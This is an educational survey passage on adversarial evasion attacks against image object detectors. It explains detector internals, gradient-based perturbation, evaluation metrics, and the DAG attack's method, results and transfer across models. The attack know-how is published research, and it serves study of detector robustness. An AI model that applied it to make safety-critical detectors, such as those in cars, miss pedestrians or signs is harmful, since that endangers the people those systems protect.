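# Evasion attacks on neural object detectors at test time

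## How object detectors work and how a test-time attack is measured

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label ("person", "stop sign") and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to find traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to spot intruders. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the image given to a trained detector, without changing the network itself, so that the detector misses objects, reports objects that are not there, or gives real objects the wrong class. The change is usually too small for a person to notice.

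Image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, have a similar weakness. Detectors are more complicated to attack because they make thousands of overlapping predictions per image about whether an object exists, where it is and what it is, and the attacker has to corrupt enough of them at once. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) selects four representative attacks that do this by altering pixels across the whole image: Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA) and Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG). All four exploit gradients, which are also used in training, so it helps to know first what a detector computes and what its training optimizes.

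### From pixels to a short list of boxes

Most detectors generate far more candidate boxes than they output. In the notation of Chow and colleagues, the network turns an image into S candidates, each consisting of a box's center, width and height, an objectness score C, and a list of class probabilities p. The objectness score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. The class probabilities estimate what kind of object it would be.

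Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain objects and then classify them. The best-known design is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren et al., 2015). A backbone, which in the paper's main experiments is the image-classification network VGG16, converts the image into a coarse grid of features. A small region proposal network (RPN) then slides over the grid. At each position it considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, it outputs an objectness score and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit a nearby object. An image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 60 × 40 × 9, or roughly 20,000, anchors. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 regions, and at test time only the 300 with the highest scores go on to the second stage, which classifies each region as one of the known classes or "background" and adjusts its box again.

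When Ren and colleagues switched those scores off at test time and passed on 100 regions at random, mean average precision (mAP, the standard accuracy score, here on a scale of 0 to 100) was 44.6, compared with 55.1 for the 100 top-scoring regions. With 1,000 random regions, mAP was 55.8 because enough good regions got through by chance. An attacker can do more damage than random selection by pushing the good regions to the bottom of the ranking. The design is eleven years old, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice for autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

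One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes in a single pass. YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) lays three grids over the image and predicts three boxes in every cell. For an input of 416 by 416 pixels, the grids have 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, according to the review *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), giving 10,647 candidate boxes. With the 80 classes of the COCO dataset, each candidate has 85 numbers: four for the box, one for objectness and 80 for the classes. The model estimates separately whether each class applies, so a single box can be both "woman" and "person".

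SSD, the other one-phase detector that attack papers commonly use, has no objectness score. Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, gave it an extra "background" class instead, and an empty box is simply one where background wins. At 300 by 300 pixels it outputs 8,732 candidates. The attraction of a single pass is speed: their SSD ran at 59 images a second, and Faster R-CNN at 7. (Detection transformers such as DETR, a newer kind, output a set of boxes directly and do without most of the clean-up that follows here.)

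Two filters cut the thousands of candidates down to a few boxes. The first, a confidence threshold, drops every candidate whose confidence is below a set value. In YOLOv3, a candidate's confidence is its objectness score times its highest class probability. The second, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, then repeats with the most confident box that remains. Liu and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.01, ran NMS separately for each class with an overlap limit of 0.45, and kept at most 200 boxes per image.

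"Overlap" here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If two identical squares are offset sideways by a fifth of their width, their IoU is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. An offset of a third of the width lowers it to 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept a box that is misplaced by that much.

NMS also makes hiding an object harder than inventing one. If an attacker pushes only the highest-scoring box on a pedestrian below the threshold, the best of the boxes that NMS would have deleted takes its place. SSD's training encourages this redundancy by teaching the network to give high scores to every default box that overlaps an object by more than 0.5. The attacker therefore has to suppress the whole cluster to hide the pedestrian, but only has to push one candidate out of thousands over the threshold to invent one.

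### Training changes the weights, an attack changes the image

A detector learns by minimizing a loss, a number that grows with its errors on labeled training images. Chow and colleagues write the loss as a sum of three parts, one for each thing a candidate predicts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{obj} + \mathcal{L}_{bbox} + \mathcal{L}_{class}$$

The details of the loss vary by detector. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives them for YOLOv3. Training first assigns each real object to one candidate, which becomes responsible for it. For a responsible candidate, the objectness part is −log C, which is close to zero when C is near 1 and large when C is near 0. For every other candidate, it is −log(1 − C), which penalizes confidence in an empty box. The box part is the squared error in the center coordinates and in the square roots of width and height. The class part applies the same logarithmic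 penalty to each class probability. Two weighting factors set how much the empty boxes and the box errors count.

In YOLOv3, a candidate with no assigned object adds nothing to the box or class parts of the loss, as Redmon and Farhadi note. Objectness is therefore the only part of the loss that applies to all 10,647 candidates, which makes it the natural target for an attacker who wants the detector to miss real objects or report false ones.

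Faster R-CNN's loss has objectness and box terms for its RPN, and class and box terms for its second stage. SSD's loss has only class and box terms, with a background class in place of a separate objectness term. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* that to hide an object from this kind of detector, an attacker lowers the object's class confidence and raises the background score.

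Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights W a small step at a time against the gradient of the loss, with a learning rate α:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_t}$$

The attack swaps the roles. The weights stay fixed, and the image x′ moves:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\, x'_t - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}^*}{\partial x'_t}\right) \right]$$

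The second equation is the general form that Chow and colleagues give for TOG, and the other gradient attacks are variations on it. L* is any loss that expresses the attacker's goal, such as the ordinary training loss with false labels, or the training loss with its sign flipped so that each step increases the detector's error. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each color value of each pixel to lower L*. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, not its size, so every value moves by the same small amount α. If the image is further from the original x than the permitted distance ε, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

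Nothing in this procedure needs special tools. The backpropagation code that trains the detector also computes gradients with respect to its input.

### What the attacker knows and how much may change

The attacks here are digital, meaning the attacker edits the image after the camera captures it and before the network processes it. This strong assumption suits an intruder inside the image pipeline, or someone uploading pictures to an online service, better than someone who can only change the scene in front of the camera. Printed patches, which concentrate a large, visible change in a small area that a camera then photographs, belong to a separate line of work from the faint whole-image perturbations treated here.

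Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker has neither. Nguyen and colleagues add an intermediate gray-box setting, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights, and builds a similar detector to practice on. The usual black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker creates a perturbation using their own detector and applies it to the victim, hoping that both make the same mistake. In 2020, Chow and colleagues wrote that all attacks on deep detectors needed model weights and became black-box only through transfer. The later survey also lists attacks that query the victim repeatedly and use the boxes and confidences it returns.

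Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the detections are wrong in any way. Object-vanishing attacks aim to remove detections, object-fabrication attacks to add false ones, and object-mislabeling attacks to change the class while leaving the boxes in place. Another difference is when the perturbation is computed. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, while a universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed in advance, that the attacker adds to any image.

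The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attack can change each pixel value. Without a limit, anyone could defeat a detector by painting the image black. Chow and colleagues use ε = 0.031 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary images store 256 brightness levels per color, so each value can move by about 8 levels. The attack's step size α is 0.008, or about 2 levels, and it takes ten steps. A pixel value that moves in the same direction every time reaches its limit at the fourth step.

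That budget is an L∞ limit, one of three common ways to measure the size of a perturbation. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. These norms can rank the same two perturbations differently. Changing every value in a 300 by 300 color image by 0.031 gives an L∞ of 0.031, an L0 of 100 percent of the pixels, and an L2 of about 16. Turning one pixel white in an all-black image of the same size gives an L∞ of 1, the largest possible, but an L0 of one pixel in 90,000 and an L2 of only 1.7. Chow and colleagues divide L2 and L0 by the number of pixels, so their values are much smaller than the raw norms.

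None of the three norms measures what a person sees. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is an attempt to come closer. For each color channel it compares the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance of the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + \kappa_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + \kappa_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + \kappa_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + \kappa_2)}$$

The constants κ only prevent division by very small numbers. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1. Brightening a whole picture evenly by eight levels leaves the variance and covariance part of the formula at exactly 1. Scattering a speckle of plus and minus eight levels over the picture lowers that part, although L∞ is the same in both cases. This makes SSIM the fairer measure for comparing attacks that optimize different norms, which is why Chow and colleagues report it alongside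 those norms.

An attack can also look for the smallest change that produces the wrong output, rather than work within a fixed budget. Chow and colleagues give this as the general definition of the problem. Either way, a drop in a detector's accuracy means little unless we know how much the attack changed the image.

### Precision, recall and average precision

A detector's score depends on which of its predicted boxes are correct. A predicted box is a true positive if its IoU with a real object of the same class reaches a threshold, traditionally 0.5. Any other box is a false positive, including a second box on an object that already has a correct one. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

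Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, so average precision (AP) covers the full range of thresholds. For each class, evaluators pool the predicted boxes from the whole test set, rank them by confidence, and compute precision and recall after each box in the ranking. AP summarizes the resulting curve as a number between 0 and 1. In the interpolated version, the precision at a given recall is the highest precision at that recall or above. According to *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective on the benchmark that made AP standard, the organizers averaged this value at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) until 2009 and used all the data points from 2010. mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. Papers usually multiply it by 100 and report it twice, as benign mAP on clean images and adversarial mAP on attacked ones.

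To see how each kind of attack changes this score, suppose the test set contains four cats, and the detector finds all four on clean images with no false alarms.

| What happens to the four cats | Boxes labeled "cat", most confident first | AP for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | true, true, true, true | 1 |
| All four vanish | none | 0 |
| Four false boxes appear, more confident than the true ones | false ×4, true ×4 | 0.5 |
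| Four false boxes appear, less confident than the true ones | true ×4, false ×4 | 1 |
| All four get the label "dog" | none | 0 |

In the third row, the four false boxes come first, so precision is 1/5 at the first true box, then 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8. The highest precision is the last one, 0.5, so the interpolated AP is 0.5. A plain average of the four precisions would be 0.37.

The fourth row matters most because the detector now outputs eight cat boxes for four cats, yet AP is unchanged. False boxes ranked below the last true box don't affect AP. Redmon and Farhadi make the same complaint in their paper, where they write that "all that matters is per-class rank ordering" and show two imaginary detectors that mAP rates as equally perfect, although one fills its images with false boxes. Low-confidence false boxes barely affect AP, and "low" is relative to the confidence of the true boxes. If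 the true boxes have confidence 0.99 and the false ones 0.9, a user with the threshold at 0.7 sees all eight, and AP is still 1.

For the same reason, AP can stay high under a vanishing attack. Suppose an attack lowers the detector's confidence in all four cat boxes from 0.9 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. Chow and colleagues note that their Faster R-CNN outputs only boxes above 0.7 by default, so its user would see none of the four. An evaluation that keeps every box above 0.01, as SSD's does, would still include the same four boxes in the same order, and the AP would be 1.

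An attacker also needs many false boxes to bring mAP close to zero. With N of them ranked above the four true ones, AP is 4/(4 + N), so reaching 0.05 takes 76. When a fabrication attack does bring mAP close to zero, either many false boxes outrank the true ones or the true boxes have gone missing as well. A vanishing attack lowers recall directly. If one cat in four disappears, AP falls to 0.75 by the newer method and to 8/11, or about 0.73, by the older one.

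In the last row, mislabeling reduces the AP for "cat" to zero, and its effect on the AP for "dog" again depends on rank. If there are also four real dogs, the AP for "dog" drops to 0.5 when the false detections rank above the correct ones and stays the same when they rank below.

### Success rates for each goal

Cats that the detector misses and cats that it labels as dogs both score 0 under mAP, so mAP does not show whether an attacker achieved their goal. Chow and colleagues therefore define a separate attack success rate for each goal.

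The success rate of a vanishing attack is the share of objects detected on the clean images that no box covers after the attack. A box covers an object if its IoU with the object is above a chosen threshold, regardless of the class label. A cat that the detector still boxes but now labels as a dog therefore has not vanished.

The success rate for fabrication is the share of images on which the detector outputs at least one more box after the attack than before. If the detector loses five real objects in an image and gains five false ones, the attack counts as a failure even though it fabricated objects, because the total number of boxes has not changed.

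For mislabeling, the rate is the share of objects found on clean images that, after the attack, still have a box in roughly the same place but with the exact label the attacker chose. A looser measure, the misdetection rate, accepts any wrong label.

The vanishing and mislabeling rates compare the detector's output under attack with its own output on clean images, not with human annotations. A high success rate against a poor detector can therefore be based on very few objects, and removing a false alarm counts as a success. The rates are informative alongside mAP, which does use the annotations, but on their own they can make an attack look more effective than it is.

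### Why VOC and COCO scores do not compare

Nearly all the attack results come from two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2010) describes VOC, the older of the two, as both a set of annotated images and a standard procedure for evaluating detectors on them. VOC has 20 object classes. COCO has 80, and its objects tend to be smaller. Chow and colleagues use 16,551 training images and 4,952 test images from the combined 2007 and 2012 editions of VOC, and 117,264 training images and 5,000 test images from the 2014 edition of COCO.

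The two also come with different scores under the same name. VOC's mAP counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. COCO's usual mAP repeats the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results. Ren and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report both, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the harder dataset from the effect of the stricter score:

| Detector | VOC 2007, IoU 0.5 | COCO, IoU 0.5 | COCO, average over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
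|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 73.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 |
| SSD, 300 × 300 input | 74.3 | 41.2 | 23.2 |
| SSD, 512 × 512 input | 76.8 | 46.5 | 26.8 |

Each design scores about 30 points lower on COCO, though the detectors also differ because each dataset has its own trained version. The last two columns describe the same detectors on the same images, and averaging over stricter IoU thresholds lowers the scores by another 18 to 21 points, close to half of what was left. Redmon and Farhadi report 57.9 for YOLOv3 at IoU 0.5 and 33.0 on the COCO average.

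They also object to the stricter score. VOC's organizers deliberately chose a low threshold of 0.5 because the hand-drawn boxes in the data were imprecise. People also have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye. This is a fair point about everyday accuracy, but for attacks, the choice of score determines which kinds of damage are measured. If a perturbation loosens every box of a class, lowering its IoU with the object from 0.92 to 0.62, the VOC score for that class stays perfect. The COCO average falls from 0.9 to 0.3 because the boxes pass three of the ten thresholds instead of nine.

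Papers use "AP" and "mAP" inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for the average over classes at one IoU threshold and "mAP" for the average over thresholds, while Chow and colleagues, as in the VOC tradition, use "mAP" for the average over classes. When a paper gives a COCO score without naming the threshold, readers can often tell which measure it used from the size of the number. Chow and colleagues report a benign mAP of 54.16 for YOLOv3 on COCO, which is almost certainly an IoU 0.5 score because it is close to the 57.9 that YOLOv3's designers measured at that threshold and far above the 33.0 they measured as an average over thresholds. The starting score also limits how many points an attack can remove, so the largest possible drop is 83 points for a detector that starts at 83 on VOC but only 33 for one that starts at 33 on the COCO average.

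## Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and the misclassification of region proposals

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) is the oldest of the four attacks. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, based it on the observation that a detector is largely an image classifier run many times on the same picture. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN classifies each proposed region separately, and a semantic segmentation network classifies each pixel. Researchers already knew how to change an image classifier's single label, so the new problem was to change hundreds of labels with one perturbation.

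In the slides for their conference talk, Xie and colleagues claim to be the first to "systematically" generate adversarial examples for both semantic segmentation and object detection. The word "systematically" matters because another group wrote two papers on attacking segmentation networks at about the same time.

### The loss and the loop

The attacker starts with N proposals on the clean image and assigns each proposal tₙ, whose true class is lₙ, a wrong class l′ₙ. Xie and colleagues choose the wrong classes by randomly shuffling the 21 VOC classes (20 kinds of object plus "background") for each image, so that no class maps to itself. All the dogs in an image therefore get the same wrong label, perhaps "train", and all the people get another. One of the 20 object classes is always assigned "background", and the attack tries to make the detector miss objects of that class.

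The loss adds up, over all the proposals, the score of the true class minus the score of the wrong one:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X,t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X,t_n)\right]$$

Here f is the network's raw score, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When the network assigns a probability of 99.99 percent to "dog", a small change to the image hardly moves that probability, so its gradient is close to zero. The raw score can still have a useful gradient, which helps the attacker.

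Each round starts by running the network on the current image Xₘ and finding the proposals whose highest-scoring class is still the true one. Xie and colleagues call these the active targets, Tₘ. Only they contribute to the gradient:

$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in T_m}\left[\nabla_{X_m} f_{l'_n}(X_m,t_n) - \nabla_{X_m} f_{l_n}(X_m,t_n)\right]$$

The attacker rescales this so that its largest entry equals γ = 0.5, and adds the result to the image:

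$$X_{m+1} = X_m + \frac{\gamma}{\lVert r_m \rVert_\infty}\, r_m$$

Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so no value moves by more than half a brightness level in a round. The loop ends when the true class is no longer the highest-scoring class for any proposal, or after 150 rounds. DAG's step keeps the proportions of the gradient, unlike TOG's sign-based step, so a pixel value whose gradient is a tenth of the largest moves a tenth as far.

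DAG recomputes the active set each round, so the attack concentrates on the proposals that the network still classifies correctly. A proposal drops out of the sum once the network misclassifies it and rejoins if it later returns to its true class.

This also makes the stopping rule looser than the loss suggests. Suppose a proposal has raw scores of 9 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 2 for "train", and its assigned wrong label is "train". The attack pushes "dog" down and "train" up, but "cat" may overtake "dog" first. The proposal then leaves the active set as a cat. Nguyen and colleagues classify DAG as a targeted attack, which is true of the direction in which it pushes. The loop, however, only checks that the true class has lost. (UEA later reuses the DAG loss to train a network that generates perturbations.)

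### A stopping rule in place of a budget

DAG has no ε and no projection step, so the perturbation keeps growing until the attack succeeds or reaches its maximum number of rounds. With 150 steps of half a level each, the perturbation can reach at most 75 levels, about nine times the 8 levels that Chow and colleagues allow TOG.

Real runs stay far below that. The average run took 47.05 rounds for a Faster R-CNN with the small ZFNet backbone and 41.42 for one with VGG16. In a run of average length, a pixel value could therefore change by at most about 24 levels with ZFNet and 21 with VGG16, and only if every round moved it by the full step in the same direction. In the paper's opening example, the largest change is less than 10 levels.

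The typical change is much smaller still. Xie and colleagues measure it as the root mean square of the pixel changes:

$$p = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\lVert r_k\rVert_2^2\right)^{1/2}$$

K is the number of pixels and rₖ is the change to the three color values of pixel k, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the detectors, p lies between 0.0015 and 0.0027, or about 0.4 to 0.7 of one brightness level, which people are very unlikely to see. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so rounding would erase any change smaller than half a level. Xie and colleagues describe clipping the values to the range 0 to 255 but don't mention rounding. An attacker inside the image pipeline could pass fractional values straight to the network, but someone uploading a picture might lose some of the perturbation when saving the file.

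The lack of a budget also affects how to read DAG's mAP figures. The attack perturbs each image roughly as much as it needs to, so difficult images change more than easy ones. Adversarial mAP then mostly reflects how often the loop reaches its goal, and is a poor measure of the damage that a given amount of change can do. Nguyen and colleagues leave DAG's perturbation constraint blank in their table of attacks. A DAG score therefore can't be compared at equal strength with one from an attack limited to 8 levels, unless someone also measures the size of both perturbations.

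### Why the attack needs thousands of proposals

This scheme can fail because the attacker collects the proposals from the clean image, and the RPN outputs a different set for the perturbed image. The attack didn't target these new proposals, so the network may classify them correctly and still detect the dog, even if it misclassifies every original proposal.

Xie and colleagues solve this problem by attacking so many proposals that any new one is likely to lie close to one already attacked. The RPN runs its own NMS with an IoU limit of 0.70, which they raise to 0.90 while computing the perturbation. This increases the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000.

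A higher limit keeps boxes that are much closer together. Take two boxes of the same size, each 200 pixels wide, with one shifted sideways. At a limit of 0.70, both are kept only if the shift is at least 35 pixels. At 0.90, about 11 pixels is enough. Xie and colleagues expect the misclassification to spread from an attacked box to its close neighbors. The loss doesn't guarantee this, so they rely on experiments. With perturbations made on the ZFNet detector, mAP fell as the limit rose from 0.6 to 0.9, both for that detector and for a second ZFNet detector with more training data. A higher limit also slows the attack, since a larger set of targets takes more rounds to defeat.

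Of the 3,000 proposals, Xie and colleagues attack only the "positive" ones, which have an IoU above 0.1 with the closest real object and a confidence above 0.1 in that object's class. If several objects meet both conditions, the one with the highest IoU supplies the label. The IoU condition is very easy to meet, since a box the same size as the object would still pass if shifted sideways by four fifths of the object's width. The confidence condition therefore probably excludes most of the rejected proposals.

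DAG leaves targets whose true class is background unchanged, "for implementation simplicity", according to a footnote. It therefore doesn't try to create objects where there are none, although the segmentation version can produce a "fooling image", which people can't recognize but the network labels anyway. The rule for positive proposals relies on the human annotations of the test set. An attacker with a new photograph would have to use the detector's own output on the clean image instead.

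The same difficulty appears in detectors that don't use proposals. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection*, attacked CenterNet, which finds objects as peaks on a heatmap of likely object centers. They first attacked only the pixels that CenterNet had detected as centers, and mAP barely fell. CenterNet instead detected neighboring pixels as centers, or detected the top and bottom halves of a person as two people. Nearly all of these replacements had scores just below the detection threshold, so Liao and colleagues lowered the threshold for choosing targets and attacked them as well. This redundancy seems to be common to detectors in general, so an attack that chooses its targets in advance needs to include many candidates.

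In each round, DAG sums the gradient over every active proposal. Liao and colleagues therefore misread the method when they also claim that it is slow and transfers badly because it attacks only one proposal per iteration.

### Results on four Faster R-CNN models

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on four publicly available Faster R-CNN models, using the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007. Two models use ZFNet as the backbone and two use VGG16. In each pair, one model was trained on VOC 2007 alone and the other on VOC 2007 and 2012 combined.

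| Backbone and training data | Clean mAP | mAP after DAG | mAP with the perturbation shuffled | Size of perturbation (p × 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 | 2.4 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 | 2.7 |
| VGG16, 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 | 1.5 |
| VGG16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 | 1.7 |

The detectors lose between 91 and 97 percent of their mAP. Fewer than 1 percent of images still had active targets after the last allowed round, so unfinished attacks can't explain much of the remaining mAP. The new proposals probably account for most of it, because DAG doesn't guarantee that they will be misclassified.

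DAG mostly swaps labels, so a detector with an mAP of 3 can still output boxes. Xie and colleagues don't report separate rates for missed and mislabeled objects, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the drop in mAP.

They conclude from the table that detectors with more training data are often more sensitive to the attack. The evidence for this surprising claim is thin. It comes from two pairs of models, and the last column shows that in both pairs the model with more data also received a perturbation about an eighth larger. If the perturbation size were fixed, the difference in sensitivity might shrink or disappear.

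"Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection" also concludes that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks, arguably because an image has far more possible boxes than pixels. Its results are mixed. With VGG16 backbones, the attack took an average of 54.02 rounds on the segmentation network and only 41.42 on the detector, but with smaller backbones it took 31.78 rounds on segmentation and 47.05 on detection. The number of possible boxes is also a poor guide to the attacker's workload, because the rule for positive proposals discards nearly all of them before the attack starts.

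DAG is just as destructive on COCO. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023) reports that Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 0.35 to 0.04, on a scale of 0 to 1, at an average of 20.4 seconds per image. It also reports a fall from 0.70 to 0.05 on VOC, at 9.8 seconds per image, but this shouldn't count as a second replication because Liao and colleagues had printed the same VOC figures two years earlier and described them as already reported. Timings vary widely with the set-up. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which DAG and three other iterative attacks took from one minute to more than ten. This is too slow for attacking live video, but not for attacking a stored photograph.

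### What shuffling the perturbation proves

Xie and colleagues tested whether any noise of this strength would break the detectors by randomly reordering the rows and columns of each finished perturbation and adding the result to the image. They did this three times and averaged the results. The largest mAP loss in the table is 0.46 points, for the VGG16 model with 2007 data, which loses 63 points when the perturbation is in its original order.

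Shuffling is a good control because it changes only the positions of the values in the perturbation, so the L∞, L2 and L0 norms stay the same. The experiment therefore shows that the arrangement of the changes does the damage, and that their magnitude alone does almost none. It is also a reason to distrust robustness claims based on random noise, since a detector can withstand noise of a given size and still fail completely against an optimized perturbation of the same size.

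The control does not show which feature of the arrangement matters, because shuffling the rows and columns destroys both the perturbation's fine texture and its alignment with the objects in the image. Moving the intact pattern sideways, or adding it to a different photograph, would disrupt the alignment while preserving the texture, but Xie and colleagues report neither test. The distinction has practical importance because a pattern that worked without alignment could serve as a universal perturbation.

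### Transfer follows the backbone

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had access to the victim's weights. Xie and colleagues also added each perturbation to test images for models that were not used to generate it. These included two versions of R-FCN, another two-stage detector, with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones. The table lists each victim's mAP.

| Perturbation made on | ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | VGG16, 2007 | VGG16, 2007 and 2012 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
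|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 | 74.68 |
| VGG16, 2007 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 | 74.79 |
| VGG16, 2007 and 2012 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 | 72.78 |
| Sum of the two 2007 and 2012 perturbations | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 63.93 | 67.25 |

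Transfer is strong between models with the same backbone. A perturbation made on the first ZFNet model lowers the second model's score from 61.07 to 22.15. Transfer between the VGG16 models is weaker and depends on the direction, with one model losing 24 points and the other 37.

The two models in each pair share training images, which could exaggerate how well perturbations transfer between them. Xie and colleagues therefore added a ZFNet model whose training images don't overlap with those of the 2007 model. They found that strong transfer doesn't depend on shared training images, though these may help the attacker. Perturbations from the 2007 model reduced the added model's mAP from 56.03 to 25.40, and perturbations from the added model reduced the 2007 model's mAP from 58.70 to 30.41.

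A perturbation loses most of its effect when the backbone changes. The ZFNet perturbation that lowers the other ZFNet model's score by 39 points lowers the VGG16 model's only from 69.14 to 66.01, even though both models are Faster R-CNN detectors with the same two-phase design. R-FCN loses 2 to 6 points to any single perturbation.

Xie and colleagues tested whether perturbations transfer between tasks as well as between backbones. On a set of 687 images, perturbations made on the VGG16 segmentation network lowered the VGG16 detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33, while those made on the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63. Sharing a backbone with the target therefore helped the attack more than sharing its task. This may be because networks with the same backbone often start from the same pretrained weights, but these experiments don't separate that effect from the effect of a shared architecture.

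Recent models show much the same pattern. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) attacked eleven models for detection and instance segmentation (which outlines each object) on 1,000 driving images. They used projected gradient descent, the general loop from the previous section, with 40 steps and a budget of 16 levels. A perturbation made on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered that model's mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. The same perturbation also lowered the mAP of two other models with that backbone, from 28.7 to 2.2 for RetinaNet, a one-phase detector, and from 19.8 to 1.5 for Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model. A Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone kept more than half of its accuracy, falling from 31.8 to 17.0.

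The large budget in that experiment probably makes transfer look stronger than it would be under a tighter one. Using a different attack and a budget of 10 levels, Nguyen and colleagues found that transfer varied widely even among detectors with the same ResNet-50 backbone. A perturbation made on Faster R-CNN lowered RetinaNet's mAP by 19 percent but lowered the mAP of two other detectors with that backbone by only about 7 percent each.

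DAG's transfer also looks weak outside the original tests. In *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors*, DAG images made on Faster R-CNN, then saved as JPEG files and reloaded, lowered CenterNet's mAP from 0.71 to 0.65 with one backbone and from 0.77 to 0.75 with another. JPEG compression may have removed part of the perturbation, but an attacker who uploads photographs would usually face the same compression.

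### Adding perturbations together

If a perturbation made on one backbone hardly affects another, an attacker can combine several without much interference. Xie and colleagues describe perturbations from different architectures as roughly "orthogonal". For two networks A and B, with perturbations r_A and r_B, the idea is that

$$f^{B}(X + r_A) \approx f^{B}(X) \quad\text{and so}\quad f^{A}(X + r_A + r_B) \approx f^{A}(X + r_A)$$

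Networks A and B then each respond to the sum almost as they do to their own perturbation. The last row of the transfer table supports this, as the sum reduces the two models that supplied it to 2.13 and 4.28 mAP, almost as low as each model's own perturbation does.

The result for R-FCN is more useful because R-FCN was not used to generate either perturbation. With the ResNet-50 backbone, the summed perturbations lower its mAP from 76.40 to 63.93, a loss of 12.5 points, while separately they lower it by 4.1 and 5.9. Xie and colleagues also summed four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, and tested them on a separate set of 110 images, where R-FCN with ResNet-101 fell from 80.20 to 64.52. This loss of 15.7 points is less than the 19.4-point total of the four separate losses, so the effects don't simply add up. Because the 110-image set is small, the results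 on the full test set are a safer guide to what summing can achieve. In both cases R-FCN keeps at least 80 percent of its clean mAP, far more than detectors keep when DAG has access to their gradients.

A sum is also a larger perturbation than its parts. For the four-way sum, p reaches 0.0040, while the four separate perturbations average between 0.0015 and 0.0029. Xie and colleagues repeated the shuffling control on the two-way sums, and the shuffled versions lowered R-FCN's score by less than half a point, so the extra noise alone isn't responsible. But they didn't scale up a single perturbation to the size of the sum, so it's hard to separate the benefit of mixing architectures from the benefit of enlarging one perturbation that already transfers a little.

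Later work also uses several networks but optimizes one perturbation against all of them together. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) does this for detectors and segmentation networks, and reports that the weight given to each surrogate (a model that stands in for the victim) is critical to success. This makes sense because a surrogate with large gradients can dominate an unweighted sum. Variety also helps. Nguyen and colleagues found that perturbations made on four surrogates of different designs lowered the mAP of every unseen detector more than perturbations made on two. This approach takes more memory and computing time, and the attacker needs a varied set of working detectors.

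## Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) and the failure of the region proposal network

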